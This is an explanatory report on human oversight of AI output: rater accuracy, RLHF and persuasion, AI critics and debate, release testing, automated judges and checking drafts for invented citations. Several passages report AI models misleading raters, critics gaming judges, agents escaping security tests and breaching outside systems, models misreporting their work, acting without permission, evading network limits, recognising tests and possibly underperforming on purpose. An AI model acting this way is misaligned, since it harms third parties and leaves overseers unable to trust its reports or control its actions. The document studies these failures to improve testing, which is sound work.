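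The researchers also randomly assigned some workers to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. The extra work made people flag fewer figures, so they missed more errors. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors in their abstract, but the same workers also wrongly marked fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though accuracy didn't differ after controlling for other factors. Whether to require corrections therefore depends on whether missed errors or wrongly marked figures are worse for the dataset.

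Two other changes made no clear difference. Workers who first saw three wrong suggestions did no better afterwards than workers who first saw three correct ones, and a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth did not improve accuracy. The bonus was small and most workers could not win it, so this is weak evidence about the effect of better pay. The result does fit the pattern of errors, because a bonus can't help workers apply a rule they don't understand.

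Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age or sex did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. These results don't yet justify hiring sceptics, because only 1,230 of the workers had answered the attitude survey and attitudes weren't randomly assigned. The task also favoured people inclined to reject suggestions, since more than half of those that counted were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same inclination could lower accuracy.

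### Judging a system that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this more realistic case in *Confirmation Bias*. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and asked them to judge its answers to hard questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model was right on three-quarters of the questions.

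In the first experiment, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe more fully in a longer version of the paper, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time. Careful questioning sometimes worked, though. In 72 cases people reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong, and in 40 of these they had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies.

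In the main experiment, which gave people more time and better sources, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4 over several weeks, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. After the research, their confidence in the model's answer rose on average even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. In a difficult field, a beginner who finds no contradiction may not know where to look. The participants' final accuracy was roughly 74%, about what they would have scored by always agreeing with the model.

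These judges were not specialists, and a lawyer would presumably have caught more of the errors in contract law. But the result also casts doubt on more encouraging earlier work. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they asked the model nothing. This suggests that they answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy adds less as models become able to answer the questions raters can already answer.

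### Do models learn to persuade their raters?

If raters accept convincing wrong answers, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers. For stories, the share accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

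Researchers often cited the study as evidence that ordinary training has this effect, until Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code. The software had cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

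Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three set-ups, using a newer base model and giving both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy fell back to near chance. However, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

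Wen and colleagues reply in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that such cuts are common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper did not mention either limitation. Its figures can't show how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they are better evidence of what happens when the judge lacks the source. Raters who compare two clinic letters without the notes also lack the source, and a provider can fix this by giving them the notes.

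Chandna and colleagues accept that this risk has already materialised in products, through training on users' own feedback. Shapira and colleagues mention a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in its model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

### AI-written critiques as help for raters

One proposed remedy is to have a second model write a critique of each answer, so that the rater starts with a list of possible faults. Finding a fault in a long answer is slow, but checking a suspected one can be quick. For example, a rater who reads "the letter leaves out the kidney test ordered in the notes" can go straight to the right line.

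The best recent evidence in favour comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. When the judge saw only the solution, the trained model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the other version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, and earned more reward the less the judge accepted the solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

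The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left less room for a complicated objection. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, a critic will probably learn to fool the judge by default. In a similar experiment that they discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that a critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, although the trained model's accuracy still improved.

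Human judges have benefited less consistently from debate. Kenton and colleagues review earlier debate experiments. In some, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In one, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Other experiments had better results when the debaters could see information the judge could not.

Recchia and colleagues tried two simpler forms of help. In their first experiment, half the participants read model-written arguments for both possible answers. The arguments gave no significant benefit overall. Participants who read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned to test this. In the second experiment, half the participants received a list of research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, against 74% for those without the list. For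 the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and following the others used up research time.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with such a method than with only the answer a leading model had chosen to defend. Their own tests used models from 2023, and a current model would probably write sharper critiques. Its bad critiques would also be more persuasive, so a rating team needs to compare raters' accuracy with and without critiques on items whose answers it already knows. The comparison should include correct answers, because a model that criticises every answer will also lead raters to reject correct ones.

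## Testing before release and the decision to release

Unlike raters, who judge a model's answers to change the model, testers judge them to find out whether anyone should use it, and for what. The provider tests the model before putting it on the market. The deployer then has to test it again, because it adds its own instructions, documents and staff that the provider has not seen.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

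Experts score a draft clinic letter against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, with points for each item. Testers can't compare the draft with one correct version because two good letters can differ in almost every sentence.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) describe how much work a usable rubric takes. They wanted to score doctors' reasoning about a patient as well as the final diagnosis. Each doctor gave three likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final choice and up to three next steps. A plausible diagnosis earned one point, and a fully correct finding or next step earned two.

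Before the trial, three experienced physicians independently scored 65 cases from 13 pilot participants, and the team used the results to revise the rubric and choose the cases. In the trial, two scorers marked each case without knowing whether the doctor had used a language model. If their scores differed by more than 10%, they met to discuss the case. Weighted kappa, a version of the agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses, was a respectable 0.66. Even so, a small gap between two products' scores could result from disagreement between scorers.

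A hospital's rubric should also fail any letter with a serious error, such as a wrong dose, however good the rest of the letter is. If the rubric only deducted two points out of twenty for the wrong dose, the letter could still score 90%.

Goh and colleagues used cases that had never been published, so the cases could not have been in the model's training data. For the same reason, when a provider tests its own model, it matters whether the tests were built before or after training. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, and amended it six days later to clarify which tests of the model's behavior it had built after training.

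### Trying to make the system fail

In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people look for inputs that make a system fail. They first decide which failures matter, then vary the wording, length and content of their inputs, repeating each one because the same input can produce different outputs. For the letter tool, testers might write notes in which a consultant stops a drug and later restarts it, or in which two patients share a surname. They report the failures to the developers and keep the inputs to test later versions. Because testers pick hard cases, ten failures in 100 attempts do not mean that one ordinary letter in ten will be wrong.

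Incidents are a good source of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

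OpenAI warns in the amended system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. OpenAI's own test also concerned a model exceeding its permission, but it ranked the two models in the opposite order. A buyer who had read only OpenAI's result would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the institute's scenario.

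Even within one setting, a system that passes every test may still fail in use. If it has no failures in n independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if a test of 300 letters finds no wrong doses, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that sends 30,000 letters a year would send about 300 with a wrong dose.

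### Checking an automated judge against people

Experts can't score tens of thousands of answers, so testers often have a language model judge them against the rubric. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model's agreement with people on a small sample gives limited assurance that it judges reliably. The researchers, who work at the RAND Corporation, altered answers in ways that should change the verdict, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the rubric, and in ways that shouldn't, such as adding blank lines.

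None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four sets of material. Layout changes generally reduced the judges' reliability more than paraphrasing did. The judges also did better on yes-or-no questions about harmful content than on marking school essays from 1 to 6. Newer models have since overtaken these four, and most tests used only ten original items, so the study is stronger evidence that judges need checking than that any particular one is worth buying.

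The study's most complex material was logs of AI agents at work. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected verdict on 11 of 16 logs with an inserted violation and on 15 of 16 logs altered to follow the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 14 and 12, respectively. Claude apparently tends to miss violations and Gemini to raise false alarms, but with only 16 logs of each kind, a score of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 86%. Another model had written the violations, and people had to edit 14 of those 16 logs before the test.

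Suppose the hospital's experts score 200 letters and find that 20 leave out a follow-up test. A judge that passed every letter would agree with them 90% of the time and be useless. The hospital should therefore work out the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately. If the judge flags 18 of the 20 faulty letters and 9 of the 180 sound ones, its catch rate c is 90% and its false-alarm rate f is 5%. The hospital can then correct the judge's count on letters that nobody has scored:

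true share of faulty letters = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

If the judge flags 12% of the next 5,000 letters, the estimate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. This depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, f. If f were really 9%, which a sample of 180 sound letters can't rule out, the estimate would be below 4%. The experts need to score a fresh sample whenever the judge's model, its instructions or the layout of the letters changes.

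### What a buyer has to test again

When the hospital sets up the letter tool, it adds a template, instructions about tone and a link to its records, and any of these can cause errors that the supplier never saw. The UK Government's playbook advises public bodies to involve commercial staff from the start and says that a contract can require a supplier to disclose information about its system. The hospital would want to know which model the letter tool runs on and how the supplier tested the tool, and to be told before the model changes.

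The hospital can use one set of old notes to adjust its instructions, but it needs a second set for the final test. If the team keeps changing the instructions until the drafts from the first 100 notes look right, a good result on those notes is weak evidence that the instructions will work on others. The second set is also worth keeping so that the hospital can repeat the test when the supplier replaces the model.

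### Why a model's score does not predict the pair's

All these tests score the system by itself, but patients receive letters that a consultant and the system have produced together. In Goh and colleagues' trial in late 2023, 50 doctors in the United States had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) was well within the range of chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

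Every doctor whose transcript survived had used the model, but Goh and colleagues think the way the doctors worded their questions may explain part of the gap. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, while the doctors asked whatever occurred to them. The doctors may also have rejected good suggestions, which the scores alone can't show. The comparison with the model alone was exploratory and rested on three runs through the cases. The model's estimated 16-point advantage over the control group could plausibly be as small as 2 points. Today's models are also much stronger than GPT-4, so the trial can't predict how a doctor would do with a current one. It does show that a doctor using a high-scoring model won't necessarily score highly.

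Simple arithmetic shows how a person can lower the score, if the model answers first and the person then decides what to keep:

pair's accuracy = m · k + (1 − m) · r

Here m is the share of answers the model gets right, k is the share of those right answers that the reviewer leaves right, and r is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects. In an invented example, a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer keeps 85% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer corrects 4 and spoils 13 or 14, so the pair gets about 80% right. If she kept 95% of the right answers, she would still have to correct 45% of the wrong ones to match the model alone.

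As a model improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that she might wrongly change. If the model is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers lowers overall accuracy even if she corrects every error. She may still be worth having if the errors she corrects are dangerous and the ones she introduces are trivial. An organisation can find this out only by testing her and the model together.

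### A pilot with the people who will use it

The hospital could begin with a silent phase, in which the tool drafts letters that nobody sends while consultants dictate as usual. Testers check both sets of letters against the notes. In the next phase, consultants in two clinics edit and sign the drafts, and testers check the signed letters, because editing can improve or worsen a draft. Comparable clinics that still dictate serve as the control group. Without them, the hospital might blame the tool for errors that consultants also make when they dictate.

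The pilot needs ordinary staff with ordinary workloads, because volunteers who like the tool and get twice the usual time for each letter will produce results that other staff can't repeat.

Small pilots can't reliably show whether rare errors have become less common. The hospital would need about 1,140 letters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2%. Goh and colleagues sized their trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A month-long pilot in two clinics will still show whether consultants open the notes, how long each check takes, and whether they know whom to tell when the tool goes wrong.

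Providers do something similar when they release a model in stages. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it continued testing before the wider release. Staged release limits the harm from a fault, but without a control group, providers learn little about whether customers do better work with the model.

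### Deciding whether to release

The organisation should write down its thresholds before anyone sees the results. Once a team has spent six months on a tool, a missing test in 3% of letters can start to look acceptable, although everyone would have called it too many at the outset. The hospital's thresholds might look like this:

| What the hospital measures | Threshold | If the tool misses it |
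|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses in drafts | None in 300 letters | No release |
| Missing follow-up tests in signed letters | No more than in dictated letters | Release for short notes only, after a new test |
| Consultant's time per letter, checking included | No longer than dictation | No extension to other clinics |

One named person then decides whether to release the tool. The UK Government's playbook calls for an AI review board or a board at programme level. Such a board can question the evidence, but if a whole committee approves a release, each member can assume that someone else read the test report. At the hospital, the medical director decides, and she should not also be responsible for the project's budget. If she releases the tool despite a missed threshold, she records her reason and a date for reviewing the exception.

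Testers who disagree should be able to put their objection in the same record, in their own words, and get a written answer. Suppose a tester writes that almost none of the 300 letters were about patients on more than ten medicines. The medical director may still go ahead with the release, but she must either exclude those patients or explain why she hasn't. If a dose for such a patient later turns out to be wrong, the hospital will know it had a warning.

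She sets the conditions for withdrawing the tool at the same time, before anyone depends on it. They might be a wrong dose in any signed letter, a change of model without notice, or the loss of the dictation service that would replace the tool. The record also has to name who can suspend the tool when she is away.

### OpenAI stops a release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan on 28 September after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

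Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but OpenAI found it hard to combine that persistence with respect for limits. A single average score could have hidden the problem, because the model had become better at its work but worse at staying within its instructions.

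OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, so the tests evidently had some influence despite commercial pressure. It is less clear whether the company had set a threshold beforehand. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain referring to a "bar", but the quoted remarks give no figure.

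Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's own summary of its tests. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as intended, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the two faults behind the September decision. OpenAI may have found the remaining fault mild enough to accept, or it may have lowered its standard. Outsiders could tell which if OpenAI had published its thresholds before testing.

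### Supervising the test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. Testing is supposed to find out what a system might do before it can do any harm, but these evaluations harmed organisations that had no part in them.

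The same mistake is possible with much simpler tools. If a tester runs old clinic notes through the letter tool while it is still connected to the hospital's mailing system, real patients could receive letters about treatment that ended years ago. A second person should therefore check, before the test starts, what the system can reach and whose data it will use. Someone with the authority to stop the test at once also has to watch it. Mint reports that an OpenAI model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got round its network restrictions during training in September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

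A faulty set-up can also ruin a result without harming anyone. In Wen and colleagues' study of persuasive models, the software cut stories so short that the right answer was often missing, and the scores alone did not show this. Testers should read a sample of complete inputs and outputs, especially when a result is surprisingly good.

Some models now also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. In the summary that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports more such signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also saw little progress in the newer model's biological knowledge, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model held back on the tests, but the two organisations could also have measured different things. Testers can reduce the problem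 by using material that looks like real work, such as the simulation in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which is based on the company's internal use of its coding product. After release, testers can compare the model's behaviour in the test with a sample of its work.

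## Checking a generated text before it is used

Release tests estimate how often a system goes wrong, but they can't show whether a particular draft is faulty, so someone still has to check it. Reading it from top to bottom is a poor way to do this, because a reader who starts with a fluent draft tends to judge only what is in it.

### A check in six steps

A more reliable check goes like this:

1. Before opening the draft, note what it must contain.
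2. Split the draft into claims that are each either true or false.
3. Trace every claim to a source, and read the source.
4. Look for omissions, using the notes from step 1 and the sources.
5. Test whether the conclusions follow.
6. Accept, edit or reject the draft, and record why.

Suppose a hospital has tried out a new infusion pump, a machine that delivers medicine into a vein at a set rate. A member of the equipment team gives a generative tool the ward's records, the nurses' comments, the supplier's quotation and the manufacturer's safety notice, and asks for a short briefing. The tool produces this (every detail is invented):

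> Ward 6 tested the new infusion pump for four weeks. False alarms fell from 48 a week to 12, a drop of 75%. Marsh and Oduya (2024) found a similar drop in three other hospitals. The new pump costs £200 less than the current model, and nurses found it easy to use. The hospital should introduce it on all wards in March.

The head of nursing has to approve the briefing. Before she opens it, she spends two minutes listing what a briefing on new equipment should cover: the trial's result, the price, any known safety problem and what staff will have to do differently. If she read the draft first, her list would probably match it.

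She then splits the draft into claims and looks for the source of each. The sentence about false alarms contains three claims, and she checks them separately because a reader who has confirmed part of a sentence easily accepts the rest.

| Claim in the draft | What she finds |
|---|---|
| 48 false alarms a week before the trial | 48 in the ward's records |
| 12 a week during the trial | 21 in the ward's records |
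| A drop of 75% | 56%, using the correct figures |
| A similar drop in three other hospitals | No trace of the study |
| £200 cheaper | £200 cheaper in the quotation |
| Nurses found it easy to use | 9 of 11 nurses agreed |

Tracing finds the false figure. Checking the arithmetic would not have found it, since 12 really is 75% less than 48.

She also finds the fabricated reference by tracing it. The study isn't among the papers her colleague gave the tool, he can't produce a copy, and the hospital librarian finds no record of it. Asking the tool for a copy would have been a mistake, because it could have invented that too. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, lawyers defended invented court decisions by submitting what looked like copies of them. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that ChatGPT had also generated the copies.

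Deleting the reference isn't enough, because the claim about three other hospitals then has no support. In December 2025, lawyers in a federal case in Oregon were found to have removed fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, according to a summary by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

A reviewer needs to read each cited source as well as confirm that it exists. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court filings. Of these errors, 53% were invented citations, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were false quotations. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half of the errors.

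Checking the draft's claims can't reveal the missing warning, because the draft makes no claim about safety. But her list includes known safety problems, so she opens the manufacturer's notice and reads that the battery can run out without an alarm after two hours, which matters whenever staff move a patient. She also skims the other papers for anything that would change the decision, in case her list is incomplete.

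Next she tests the reasoning. According to the ward's records, 8 of its 24 beds were closed during the trial, so false alarms per bed fell by only about a third, from 2 a week to about 1.3. That may still justify buying the pump, but a four-week trial on one ward with a third of its beds closed doesn't justify introducing it everywhere in March.

She could correct the figure and delete the reference herself, but she rejects the draft because its recommendation is based on the false figure and doesn't account for the battery. In her record she lists each fault, the document she used to find it, and the 35 minutes the check took. If she had corrected the text without recording the faults, nobody else would learn that the tool invents studies and leaves out safety notices.

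Few texts warrant a 35-minute check. For routine messages, a reviewer can keep the short list from step 1 and trace only names, numbers, quotations, references and whatever the recipient will act on. If the organisation won't pay for even that much checking, it should narrow what the tool may write.

### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually good public record of unchecked output, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports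 a total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

Many of these filings never had a professional reviewer. In Vaquill's count of the database's US entries in October 2026, 885 of 1,492 involved people who represented themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) puts their share at 64% in the UK, and Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) puts it at 83% in Canada. People without legal training may not know where to look up a case, and their filings are poor evidence of how well lawyers check.

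Vaquill's count of US entries involving lawyers nevertheless rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. One of these lawyers put his brief in a New York trademark case through three rounds of AI review, none of which involved opening the cited cases, and never checked the citations himself. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. After the court questioned the first false citations, he filed more, and in February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

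Looking up cases in a legal database does not catch every fabrication. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that contained invented police testimony, which a checker could have caught only by comparing the appeal with the trial record.

Judges' offices have also made errors with generative AI. In Mississippi, a law clerk used a generative tool for a court order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. The district court said the errors were clerical and did not affect its core reasoning. An appeals court disagreed in October 2026 and moved the case to another judge, as Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports.

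Text from specialist software still needs more checking than buyers might hope. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieve real documents. Those tools have probably improved since.

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem because there are few cases overall. But courts rule on a filing some time after receiving it, and he may still add cases from recent months. A separate Canadian database shows no decline yet, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 between January and late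 September 2026.

Charlotin's explanation fits an analysis that Nature covered in November. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the newest models rarely or never invent academic sources, though the analysis had not gone through peer review. If that holds up, reviewers will spend less time checking whether a source exists and more time checking whether it supports the claim. But many people still use older models.

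### Consultancies and publishers

Consultants sell their reports on the strength of their research, so invented sources do serious damage. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report on welfare compliance after an academic found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version and maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. Even if they did, readers of the original could not have told which findings had real sources. In June, Hale's article *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) reported numerous hallucinations in a KPMG publication about AI. The article included a warning from GPTZero that citation errors are rising. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it benefits from concern about such errors.

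Scientific papers pass through authors, editors and expert referees before publication, yet some still contain invented references. For *Fabricated citations* (2026), Topaz, Roguin and colleagues built software to check references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026). Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, reports that one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

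These shares are still small. Of the 97.1 million references checked, only about one in 24,000 was found to be fabricated. The true number is probably higher. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier (a catalogue number for medical papers) and did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed. The audit also couldn't determine who or what had invented the references, and fraudulent "paper mills" are another possible source.

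A second audit by Topaz's team covered 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering and related fields. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers. Two experts examined a random 400 of these references and confirmed 85.8% as fictitious, so people also needed to check the software's results. The rate of affected papers rose here too, from 6.3 in 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in 10,000 in early 2026.

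Correcting papers after publication is slow. Bove reports that 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers had not been retracted by the first audit. Meanwhile, other researchers can cite those papers, and a review that informs treatment guidelines may draw on them.

### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

Court cases and audits count errors that got through. To find out what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers have to give them drafts whose faults are already known. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the simulation. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

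- a misspelt medicine name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a child's diabetic emergency treated as a stomach bug.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty AI-generated drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Only five noticed the problem with a child's message.

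Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the message without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful reading would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had read the drafts carefully.

After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. Most of the drafts were trustworthy, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the doctors less vigilant. But the catch rate is only a rough estimate, because the simulation involved just 20 doctors and four errors. It also had no group that wrote its own replies, so it can't show whether doctors would have made fewer serious mistakes unaided.

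Two of the four errors were failures to warn a patient about an emergency. A doctor who had read the patient's message first and noted "send to hospital today" could have compared the draft with that note. This suggests the list in step 1 would help, although the simulation didn't test it.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, an overview of research on software that turns medical conversations into notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition software often leaves a misheard word that looks out of place, whereas a generative tool can give the wrong advice in a sensible sentence. That probably explains part of the difference. The frequency of the errors may explain more, because reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking.

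### What workers say about checking

Surveys suggest that many people skip the check. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. The University of Melbourne ran the survey with KPMG, which sells advice on managing AI and gains business when employers worry about careless staff. News reports have since made stronger claims. Cawley (2026) writes in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* that barely any workers verify what AI tells them.

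An employer can't use such figures to work out what share of errors its staff catch. Someone who once failed to check a lunch invitation may give the same answer as someone who never checks a contract. People may also misreport what they do. Bove mentions an American medical journal that found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, though only 9% of researchers had disclosed any when asked. And people who do check can still miss errors, as the doctors did.

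### How cheap drafts burden reviewers

When a person writes a briefing herself, she has to read at least some of the sources, so her manager reviews a text that she has already partly checked. With a generated briefing, the manager may be the first person to read the sources. The head of nursing needed 35 minutes to check five sentences about infusion pumps that the tool had written in seconds.

A generated draft saves an organisation time only if prompting, checking and repairing it take less time than writing the text would have. The writer and the reviewer are often different people, so the writer can save hours while the reviewer's workload grows. Suppose a policy officer used to write two briefings a week and now generates ten. If his manager still has two hours a week for review, she can spend 12 minutes on each briefing instead of an hour.

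Generated texts are already making more work for courts. Droit-inc reports that Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, has observed that people without lawyers now submit documents that are better written but contain more fictitious references, and courts must check the references one by one. According to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*, the president of the Law Society of England and Wales said that a lawyer using their own judgement would write three pages where a commercial AI tool produces 60 barely coherent ones.

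In medicine, the measured time savings from AI drafts are small or uncertain. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and notes that the effort of reviewing may offset it. Looking something up in a patient's record takes longer than that. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, few clinicians used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that their burden had eased.

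Drafts that need heavy editing can take more time than they save. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, and Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included inaccurate details. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the team, told Today's Hospitalist that rewriting three-quarters of a message may take longer than starting over. The team also found that shorter drafts are easier to correct and that adapting the tools to doctors' style could save an hour or two a day, so better drafts may save time overall.

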